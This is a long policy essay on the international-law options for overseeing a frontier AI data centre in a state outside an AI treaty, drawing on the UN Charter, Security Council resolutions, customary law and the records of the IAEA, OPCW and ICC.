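The Charter does not really break the consent rule, because almost every possible host has joined it. When the United Arab Emirates became a UN member in 1971, it accepted article 25 and with it any future Security Council decisions, including those on subjects nobody had foreseen. Under article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other international agreement, so a host could not use a trade agreement to escape a Council embargo. In 1992, Libya argued that an aviation treaty entitled it to try two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing at home. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) refused to order interim protection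 for that claim, because the Council had meanwhile demanded that Libya surrender the suspects.

Article 2(6) of the United Nations Charter requires the UN to ensure that the few states outside it act in line with its principles, as far as peace and security make this necessary. Many lawyers doubt that the article binds those states themselves. When the Security Council ordered sanctions against the white minority government of Rhodesia in 1966, it urged states outside the UN to apply them too. Switzerland, which did not join until 2002, answered that the sanctions did not bind it because it was neutral, though it promised to keep its imports from Rhodesia at their usual level. Taiwan might take a similar position on an AI embargo.

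Chapter VII sets out how the Council can act against the host:

- **Article 39:** The Council must first make one of the findings that this article lists, most likely a threat to the peace.
- **Article 40:** It may call for provisional measures that do not prejudge anyone's rights, such as a pause in training while it considers the case.
- **Article 41:** It may order measures short of force. The article mentions interrupting economic relations and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", a phrase from 1945 that would presumably cover the cables between a data centre and its users abroad.
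- **Article 42:** If such measures have failed or would be inadequate, it may authorise military action, including a blockade.

The host state would probably object that a data centre on its own soil is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

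Much therefore depends on what counts as a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define the term, and the Council has used it broadly. In 2014 the Council applied it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which no government had started. In 1995 the international criminal tribunal that the Council had set up for the former Yugoslavia described a threat to the peace as more of a political concept than a legal one, but added that the Council's discretion has limits. The Council can find a threat to the peace without finding that a state has broken the law. This helps an AI body because a state that has not joined has made no commitments to the body that it could violate.

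The Security Council has not yet worked out how article 39 of the UN Charter applies to AI, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct other states can attribute to them, but AI-enabled attacks often involve private companies, systems that are hard to observe and disputes over who is responsible.

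The argument would be easiest to make where AI involves a danger the Council already recognises. If there were good evidence that a model in the host's data centre could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, the Council could treat the case as weapons proliferation. The Council would have no precedent for calling a model a threat because its developers might lose control of it. Government experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is, and no harm on a comparable scale has occurred.

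### Resolutions that bind every state

The UN Security Council usually acts on a particular crisis, but it has several times used Chapter VII to impose broad, lasting duties on every state. Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001 after the attacks on the United States, required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. States had to report to a Council committee within 90 days.

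Several of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that was not yet in force because only four states had ratified it. The Council made the parts it copied compulsory for all UN members, nearly all of which had until then been free to accept or decline them. It left out much of the treaty's text and did not make the members parties to the treaty.

Another example is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. States must not support any such group that tries to obtain these weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and set up domestic controls over the weapons and related materials. A Chatham House briefing paper explains that the Council could make these rules binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter because it had stated, following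 its own 1992 declaration, that the proliferation of these weapons was a threat to international peace and security.

Lawyers dispute whether the Council may legislate in this way. Critics argue that the drafters of Chapter VII meant it for specific emergencies, and that general rules with no end date belong in treaties, which each state can study and refuse. In 2004 India, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, warned that the Council was taking on legislative functions that would upset its balance with the General Assembly. The way the Council prepared the resolution added to the controversy. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the five permanent members discussed an American draft among themselves for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members or the public.

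Defenders reply that nothing in article 39 limits the Council to a single crisis or country, and that all UN members agreed under article 25 to accept its decisions. The Council also adopted both resolutions unanimously. In the UN Security Council record of the 2004 meeting, France says that dialogue with other states had improved the text and strengthened support for it, and that the committee overseeing the resolution would take all its decisions unanimously. The critics have the better case on process, since fifteen governments wrote rules for more than 190. But states have largely accepted the result. Nearly all have submitted reports, and the Council has extended the committee's original two-year mandate until 2032.

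Resolution 1540 may already cover a little of what an AI oversight body would do. Its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that put certain biological AI models on its list would arguably have to secure them and control their export. But the resolution does not require any government to list them, or to test general-purpose models.

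A similar resolution on AI could go further. It might determine that the spread of AI capable of helping non-state actors make weapons of mass destruction is a threat to the peace, and then require every state to:

1. license training runs above a set amount of compute, and have independent experts test the resulting models;
2. make developers protect model weights from theft;
3. control exports of advanced chips and keep a register of large clusters;
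4. report to a Council committee on its laws and on serious incidents.

The host would then have to regulate the company in its data centre whether or not it had joined an AI body, but it could still regulate badly. The 1540 committee reviews what governments report and visits a country only by invitation, so an AI committee that worked the same way could not check whether the licences had any effect. Resolution 1540 also concerns non-state actors, and the permanent members could agree to it easily because it did not restrict their own arsenals. They would probably insist on a similar exemption for AI, which would exclude any model that the host government trained for its own army.

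### What the veto prevents

Under Article 27 of the Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, including those of all the permanent members, though in practice an abstention does not count as a veto. A procedural decision needs any nine votes. The United States therefore could not have vetoed September's briefing on frontier AI, but it could veto an order to admit inspectors.

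A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. This rule does not apply under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. The Council therefore cannot use Chapter VII against China, the United States or any host that either of them protects unless they agree.

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 show that the Security Council's permanent members sometimes agree to duties that bind all states, including themselves. A resolution on AI could do the same. But if China broke its new duties, the Council would need another vote to respond, and China could veto it, so the duties would be legally binding but unenforceable through the Council.

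States can turn to the General Assembly when a veto blocks the Security Council. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, and the Assembly condemned the invasion within a week. The Assembly can recommend sanctions but cannot order them. In an AI case, a recommendation would make sanctions somewhat easier for willing governments to justify politically, but suppliers in other countries could lawfully keep selling to the targeted state.

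The Center on International Cooperation concludes that the Security Council's permanent members lack the consensus to create even a new Council body or agenda item on AI. It suggests using existing arrangements, with regular briefings, more use of expert panels, and a clearer account of how AI relates to article 39 of the UN Charter. These steps would not bind any state, but they might spare the Council an argument over basic questions when a real case arises.

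### Customary law and the duty to prevent harm

Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty rule can gradually come to bind states outside the treaty as customary law. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. A state that objects persistently while a rule is forming can usually stay exempt.

This test is hard to meet. West Germany had signed but not ratified a 1958 treaty on the continental shelf, and Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the treaty's method for drawing boundaries bound it as customary law. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1969. It said that a treaty rule could become custom even within a short time, but only with widespread and representative participation, including by the states whose interests were specially affected. For frontier AI, those states surely include the United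 States and China. An AI treaty that both refused to join would have little chance of becoming custom, however many smaller countries ratified it.

An older customary rule may already bind states that have not joined. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Albania had no treaty with Britain about the mines, but the ICJ held it responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court said that every state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In environmental cases, the ICJ has since developed a related duty to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm across borders. In 2010, it added that a state must assess the impact of a risky industrial project beforehand.

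In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the Court said that states that have not joined the climate treaties still have a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Cooperating in much the same way as a party may allow such a state to show that it is meeting this duty, but a state that does not cooperate in this way must prove by other means that its policies are adequate. An AI body would want to tell non-members something similar, if the same duty covered AI.

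It is uncertain whether a state that has not joined an AI oversight body still has a duty under international law to prevent harm from AI on its territory. EJIL: Talk!'s *A general obligation of due diligence in international law* (2024) examines the claim that states must prevent harmful activity of any kind on their territory. That claim grew out of academic work on cyberspace and has influenced governments' positions. If no such general duty exists, lawyers have to show that states accept one for each activity, and they have hardly begun to do this for AI. *‘Handle with Care’* (Coco and Dias, 2023) approaches managing AI risks through due diligence obligations. An article on Just Security says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let AI agents be developed and deployed on their territory. Some scholars go further and derive a duty to reduce the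 risk of human extinction from the precautionary principle, but states disagree about whether that principle is customary law.

If the duty does apply to the data centre, the host state would have to take reasonable measures, which might mean a risk assessment before training and a way to shut a model down. It would not have to guarantee that nothing went wrong. If it knew that AI agents running in the data centre were breaking into foreign hospitals' computer systems and did nothing, an injured state would have a good claim against it. A claim would be much harder to make against a state that had merely allowed a company to train a powerful model, because there is no agreed standard of care.

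In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that warnings from technology executives demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, and other specialists formed the Oxford Process out of frustration with a stalemate in official groups. It issued statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that more than 100 experts signed each statement and that the group planned to address AI too. A similar statement on AI could describe what reasonable care requires of a state that hosts frontier developers. It would not bind governments, but if enough of them endorsed it and acted on it, it could help customary international law to form.

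Even when a state has a clear legal duty, there may be no court that can apply it. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and fewer than half of UN members have given general acceptance. Among the permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has. A judgment may also change little. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, recalls that a tribunal in The Hague ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea under a treaty China had joined. China's foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper", and China kept up the pressure on its neighbours.

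### Jurisdiction over companies, people and exports

Members can regulate what happens on their own territory without the host's consent. This includes setting conditions for the sale of AI services, which is the legal basis of a trading club. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil could set such conditions together with the European Union's members, requiring independent audits and testing before release.

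A state can also regulate its own companies and citizens when they work abroad. If an American developer moved its training to the host to escape an American law, Congress could require the parent company to obtain a licence for training anywhere and forbid it to send its weights out of the country. Congress could also restrict individuals. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting certain advanced chip production in China without a licence.

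These powers make it harder, but not impossible, for a firm to escape by moving. A subsidiary registered in the host state legally has the host's nationality, even if foreigners own it. The owners could sell it to local investors, hire staff from countries with no such rules, and start from an open-weight model, but they could not easily replace the chips.

Every exporting state can decide what leaves its territory. The United States also applies its export rules to some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Other governments have resisted such claims. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain and France ordered firms to honour their contracts, which meant the firms had to break one country's law or the other's. The United States lifted the ban within months. Today's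 chip controls work better partly because the Netherlands and Japan have adopted their own.

Exercising jurisdiction over a foreign-owned firm can also be expensive. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) reports that after the Dutch government intervened in a Chinese-owned chipmaker on national security grounds, the owner brought a claim for up to $8 billion under an investment treaty. A member that seized control of an AI company to stop it from supplying the host might face a similar claim. The member could invoke article 103 in its defence if the Security Council had ordered the measure, but not if a club or coalition had acted by itself.

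None of these powers lets a member enforce its laws inside the host state. An American court could fine the developer's parent company, but American agents could not enter the data centre to collect evidence without the host's permission.

### Sanctions, countermeasures and force

Members may take many unfriendly steps without showing that the host has done anything wrong. They can refuse to sell it chips, end aid, deny visas to its officials and recall their ambassadors. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the ICJ held that an American trade embargo did not violate the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But the court also held that the embargo breached a treaty of friendship between the two countries, so members would need to check what they had already promised the host.

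Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade treaty, but that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require them to be proportionate, free of force, and aimed at getting the other state to comply. The host cannot breach an AI treaty it never joined, so members would have to show that it had broken some other duty, most likely the duty to prevent harm. This is a major reason why the uncertainty about customary law matters. It is also unclear whether states not injured by the breach may take countermeasures on behalf of those that were.

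Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force. The recognised exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence under article 51, which applies if an armed attack occurs. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but training a model is not an armed attack, and members could rarely show that one was about to follow. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Council unanimously condemned the strike. In 2026 many experts, including the president of the American Society of International Law, concluded that the Israeli and American attacks on Iran violated the Charter, according to The Wire's *Over 100 International Law Experts Detail Profound Concerns About Israel-US War*. A coalition treaty could not make such a strike lawful, because under article 103 Charter obligations prevail over those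 in other treaties.

Sabotage raises the same problem. A cyberattack that destroyed the data centre's cooling system could count as force if the damage resembled a bomb's. As the Just Security article notes, international law also prohibits states from using AI agents to cause physical harm in other countries, so members could not lawfully use an agent to cause such damage. Governments disagree more about operations that only copy files or slow a system down.

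### What members could do about the data centre

The table shows what the AI body's members could lawfully do, with and without the Council, if the host is a UN member that has not joined the body and has made no other promises about AI or trade.

| Measure | Without a Council decision | With a Chapter VII decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sell chips | Lawful, but suppliers elsewhere may continue | The Council can oblige every UN member to stop selling |
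| Ban the company's products | Lawful, subject to trade agreements | Lawful, and the decision prevails over those agreements |
| Order members' own firms and citizens to stop helping | Lawful | The Council can oblige all UN members to give the same order |
| Suspend a treaty with the host as a countermeasure | Only if the host has breached a duty it owes | The Council can require it without finding a breach |
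| Send in inspectors | Only with the host's consent | The Council can order the host to admit them |
| Disable or bomb the building | Unlawful, except in self-defence against an armed attack | Lawful only if the Council authorises force |

The Royal Navy carried out an uninvited inspection in the Corfu Channel case, sweeping Albanian waters for mines weeks after the explosions. Britain told the ICJ that it had needed to secure evidence before anyone could remove it. The Court found Albania responsible for the deaths but also ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. Members of an AI body could make much the same argument if they suspected that a non-member host state was about to delete its training records, and it would probably fail for the same reason.

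## What nuclear inspection shows about referral to the Security Council

The IAEA cannot send uninvited inspectors either, but its governing body can report a government to the Security Council for breaking an inspection agreement it has accepted. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, judged that the IAEA had dealt with more violations than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. Its cases are therefore the best available guide to what a referral can do.

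### From a safeguards agreement to a referral

Under Article III of its Statute, the IAEA can inspect a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request, and it must respect states' sovereign rights. The obligation to accept inspections comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than from IAEA membership itself. Every party except the five recognised nuclear powers must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The five decide which of their sites to offer for inspection. A state can also delay inspections after joining the treaty. North Korea joined in December 1985 and was required to have an agreement within 18 months, but took more than six years to conclude one.

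Once an agreement is in force, the government declares its nuclear material. Inspectors check the declaration against records, measurements and samples, and the Agency also uses satellite images and intelligence from member states. Most discrepancies have innocent causes, such as broken equipment. If the government cannot explain one, the inspectors' department takes it to the Director General, who usually tries private talks before presenting a report to the Board of Governors.

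The Board's 35 members decide whether the state is in non-compliance. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of them for their advanced nuclear technology, and all the Agency's member states elect the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. Under Article XII.C, the Board must call on the state to correct any non-compliance it finds, and must report the matter to the Agency's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can stop technical assistance and ask for equipment back, and the member states can suspend a persistent offender by a two-thirds vote.

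The Board has never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, but it does not have to prove that a state is building a bomb. Paragraph 19 of the standard agreement lets it report a state if the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted to weapons (Carlson 2022, *IAEA safeguards*). Carlson argues that the evidence should also make diversion more likely than not, and that the state must have a chance to explain itself. An AI treaty could adopt this rule so that a member could not escape referral by shutting inspectors out of a data centre.

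The rule would be no use against a non-member, which has no agreement to break. A better model is Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which requires the Agency to notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence that arises from the Agency's work. Findlay suggests that this could cover a state that withdraws from the treaty in preparation for acquiring nuclear weapons. The founders of an AI body could write a similar clause that expressly includes non-members. The Board invoked the article against Iran in June 2025, but only alongside a finding of non-compliance (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2025).

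### The six states referred

The Board has reported six states to the Security Council.

| State | Date | Trigger | Council response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Inspectors found secret nuclear work after the Gulf War | Had already ordered Iraq to disarm in April 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme, and the Council lifted the remaining weapons-related sanctions in 2010 |
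| Romania | June 1992 | A new government disclosed that its predecessor had secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium | None | Romania had already corrected the breach |
| North Korea | April 1993 | Its plutonium did not match its declaration, and it refused a special inspection | An appeal to comply in May 1993, and sanctions from October 2006 | It left the treaty in 2003 and carried out six nuclear tests by 2017 |
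| Libya | March 2004 | Libya admitted to a secret weapons programme and agreed to give it up | A statement welcoming the decision | Libya dismantled the programme |
| Iran | February 2006, and again in September 2026 | Secret enrichment work, and later unexplained traces of uranium | Sanctions from 2006, lifted in 2016 and restored in 2025 | A deal in 2015, then war and the loss of most inspections |
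| Syria | June 2011 | A building that Israel bombed in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor | No action | Still unresolved when a new government readmitted inspectors in 2025 |

Findlay observes that none of these cases followed the simple path in the Statute. In Iraq, the Council acted three months before the Board did and relied partly on intelligence from member states. Romania and Libya came forward themselves, so the Board reported them to the Council only "for information purposes".

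The Board has also been inconsistent. The Agency's staff reported undeclared nuclear work in South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005, but the Board did not find either state in non-compliance. According to the article *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, Iran has tried to exploit such differences in treatment. An AI body would face similar complaints of unequal treatment if it referred a weak state for something it had excused in an ally of its leading members.

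Syria denied that the bombed building was a reactor and let inspectors visit the site only once, in 2008. Russia and China opposed the referral, and the Council took no action. Inspectors returned to a related site in 2025, fourteen years after the referral, because Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen in December 2024 and the new authorities let them in. Earlier samples from that site had contained particles of processed uranium, and the new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles.

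### North Korea's exit from the treaty

Inspectors first arrived in North Korea in May 1992 and soon doubted its declaration. Their analysis of its plutonium showed that it had processed nuclear fuel at times it had not declared. They asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the United States showed the Board satellite images of one of the sites, the first time the Board had seen a member state's intelligence. The Board then called for a special inspection.

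North Korea responded on 12 March by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April by 28 votes to two, with China and Libya against. The Security Council weakened a proposed demand to an appeal because China opposed it. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but it still did not admit inspectors to the waste sites. A year later the Board cut off most technical assistance, and North Korea left the Agency.

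American diplomacy achieved more than the referral had. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its main plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Agency inspectors monitored the freeze but could not settle their original questions. The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already given most of the required notice in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, but the Council could not agree on a response.

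The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. It tightened them after later tests and eventually banned most of the country's exports. North Korea kept testing and developed better weapons and longer-range missiles. The sanctions raised the cost of the programme, but by then the government had a bomb and was unlikely to give it up.

From 2009 a panel of experts working for the Security Council investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea, including smuggling at sea and cyber theft. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it does not report on behalf of the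 UN. The sanctions themselves have no end date, so Russia could not end them with a veto. A permanent member could close an AI monitoring body in the same way if the Council had to renew its mandate regularly.

### Iran from referral to war

The Security Council responded to Iran's first referral, in 2006, by demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban. Iran refused, and the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions by 2010. Over roughly the same period, Iran increased its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to thousands. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) credits the sanctions with bringing about the negotiations that followed. The Council's sanctions probably helped, but much of the economic damage came from American and European restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks, which went well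 beyond what the Council required.

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members of the Council, Germany and the European Union. As Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, points out, this gave the Agency its hardest reporting task yet. Iran accepted much closer inspection and agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent. In return, the Council would lift its sanctions once the Agency had confirmed that Iran had taken certain steps, under a resolution whose text the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces. The deal took effect in January 2016. The United States left it in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran to be keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year and later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. (Weapons need about 90 per cent.)

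The Council's resolution contained an unusual clause, known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to keep it. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution but not the sanctions' return. France, Germany and Britain made such a complaint in August 2025. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China called their return invalid and refused to recognise it.

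The snapback clause, which let the Security Council restore sanctions on Iran, worked as intended, but a similar clause would be hard to use against a state that has never cooperated with an AI body. The Council could restore the sanctions because it had imposed them before, and because all five permanent members had approved the clause when they wanted the nuclear deal. The clause was also due to expire in October 2025. The Council might use a similar clause for AI after a first settlement with the host of a suspicious data centre, but it would still need the permanent members' agreement to impose the first sanctions.

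Iran had already been at war by the time the sanctions returned. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. The vote was 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since the first attacks.

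The IAEA Board reported its finding on Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after making it. The resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger voted against it. The Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China are Iran's allies and have vetoes. The resolution also backed a diplomatic settlement, and Iran rejected the resolution's legal basis (bne IntelliNews, 2026, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*).

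Meanwhile, the Agency can no longer account for the material that worries it most. It estimates that before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot verify this. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In October the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). A month later, in his report to the Board, he suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return.

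At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). He is right that the attacks interrupted the inspections. But the Board's finding of non-compliance concerned conduct before the war, and Iran could at least declare what uranium it still has.

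### States that never joined the treaty

North Korea and Iran came before the IAEA Board because they had accepted comprehensive safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they are more like the states that would stay outside an AI body. They had no comprehensive agreement to break when they built nuclear weapons, and the Board has never reported any of them to the Security Council for non-compliance.

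The Security Council has responded weakly to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1981, when it condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor, it also called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, but Israel did not. In June 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the Council unanimously urged both to stop their weapons programmes and join the treaty. It imposed no sanctions, and neither country complied. The United States and some other governments imposed their own sanctions, but the United States lifted most of its sanctions by the end of 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

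The three states do accept facility-specific safeguards, which cover particular reactors, equipment or material, usually because a foreign supplier requires them as a condition of sale. Inspectors may then visit a reactor that uses imported technology but not a military reactor nearby. The AI equivalent would be a host that let inspectors into the halls containing imported chips but kept the rest of its data centres closed to them.

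These agreements can fail when a state learns to make what it used to import. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that the Agency could no longer verify that fuel was not being diverted at one reactor in Pakistan and another in India. Pakistan had begun to make its own fuel, which its agreement did not cover, and India's reactor had a similar problem. The Director General did not accuse either government of a breach. Both came under considerable political pressure and agreed to additional safeguards, after which the Agency could verify the reactors again. The Board obtained better access from two states outside the treaty without referring them to the Security Council, but only at facilities they had already opened. A host that added its own chips to an inspected data centre would create the same problem.

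India later obtained much better terms. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. From 1992 the group generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to states without comprehensive safeguards, but in September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, it exempted India. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards. It kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors stayed outside safeguards. It also agreed to give inspectors somewhat broader rights and to maintain its halt on nuclear tests.

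Supporters could say that the Agency inspects far more of India's industry than before, and that three decades of restricted trade had not persuaded India to join the treaty. Critics objected that India could fuel its civilian reactors with imported uranium and save its own for weapons. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one, so the decision looked like a reward for a country Washington wanted as a partner.

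An AI body could offer the data centre's host a similar bargain, giving it chips in return for partial inspection. This would probably bring in inspectors sooner than demanding full membership. However, other governments might then delay joining in the hope of better terms, and the host could move its most dangerous work to the part of its industry that remained closed to inspectors.

### What referral achieved

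Romania and Libya had changed course before the Board reported them. Iraq disarmed because it had lost a war and the Council had already ordered it to. The referral of Syria achieved nothing while Assad was in power, and North Korea became a nuclear state despite being referred. Only the first referral of Iran led fairly directly to sanctions that contributed to a settlement, and that settlement broke down when the United States withdrew.

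Referral was still useful, because it gave the Council a technical finding from an international body to act on and led to sanctions that Russia and China supported, against Iran until 2010 and against North Korea until 2017. That support has since weakened. The Board has also become more divided. It condemned Iraq by 31 votes to one in 1991, but Syria by only 17 to six in 2011, with 11 abstentions. Support on the Board partly recovered in 2026, when 23 members voted to report Iran.

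Iran's experience may discourage states from accepting inspections. Israel attacked Iran a day after the IAEA Board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations, while North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and now has nuclear weapons that deter an attack. A government deciding whether to admit AI inspectors might conclude that openness would help an enemy choose its targets. That conclusion would be too simple, since Israel also bombed a Syrian site that inspectors had never seen. But an AI oversight body would still have to give such a government some assurance that member states would not use inspection data to plan an attack.

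These six cases are also a poor sample for judging whether referral deters violations. About 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements, and most have never come under serious suspicion. Suppose that 20 of them once considered a secret weapons programme but dropped the idea for fear of inspectors and sanctions. The list of referrals would be the same if those 20 had never wanted weapons. The states that reached the Council were mostly those that the threat of referral had failed to stop, so looking only at them makes the system seem less effective than it may be. Evidence of deterrence would have to come from governments' internal records, and even those might be inconclusive because officials may have had several reasons for holding back. The threat of referral could not have deterred India, Pakistan or Israel, whose agreements did not cover their weapons work.

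### Brundage's reading of Iran

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the first attacks on Iran in June 2025. He thinks an AI inspectorate would need access to the largest data centres and enough credibility for all sides to trust its facts. The IAEA largely had access and credibility in Iran, he argues, and hardly anyone disputed its main conclusions, but the attacks went ahead anyway. He still favours an IAEA for AI and thinks the crisis might have been avoided if the 2015 deal had survived, but he argues that inspectors cannot settle what to do about a government that rejects the rules.

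He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. For AI, he thinks tracking the ten largest data centres may be quite feasible, but tracking the largest thousand much harder. It may also be very difficult to learn whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

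Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies because so few companies can make them. He mentions TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. The small number of suppliers could give members more leverage over the data centre's host than they had over Iran, which could mine and enrich its own uranium. The comparison is weaker on access, because governments agreed on most of the facts about Iran only after inspectors had worked there for years. With a non-member host, governments would start with the kind of uncertainty the Agency has faced in Iran since it lost access.

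Governments may also have less time to respond to violations involving AI. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which would have given other governments time to respond. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, though he also thinks the most dangerous activities may take months. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might help inspectors keep up. That would speed up detection, but governments would still have to decide what to do. North Korea's case moved unusually fast, yet almost a year passed between the first inspection and the Council's first resolution.

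## What the chemical weapons body and the International Criminal Court show

The IAEA has never referred India, Pakistan or Israel to the Security Council, but two other bodies have dealt with non-members more directly. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) helped investigate a gas attack in Syria in 2013, before Syria joined its treaty, and then oversaw Syria's chemical disarmament. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression, and has issued arrest warrants for the leaders of several states that never joined it.

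### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW checks whether the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention keep their promise to give up chemical weapons. Its strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which a member can request at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

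The suspected state cannot refuse, but it has up to 108 hours after the team lands to let the inspectors into the site. It also gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, so the visit might not begin until five days after the warning. In the meantime, the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving. During the visit, the state may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. These rules suit chemical weapons, which are bulky and leave traces, much better than they would suit a data centre, whose operator could delete the training records or send the model abroad by cable long before the inspectors got in.

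In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria. If a government accuses another and inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and may face a challenge inspection in return.

If a breach is particularly grave, the conference of all OPCW members must also bring it to the attention of the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the case is urgent, the Executive Council can do so directly.

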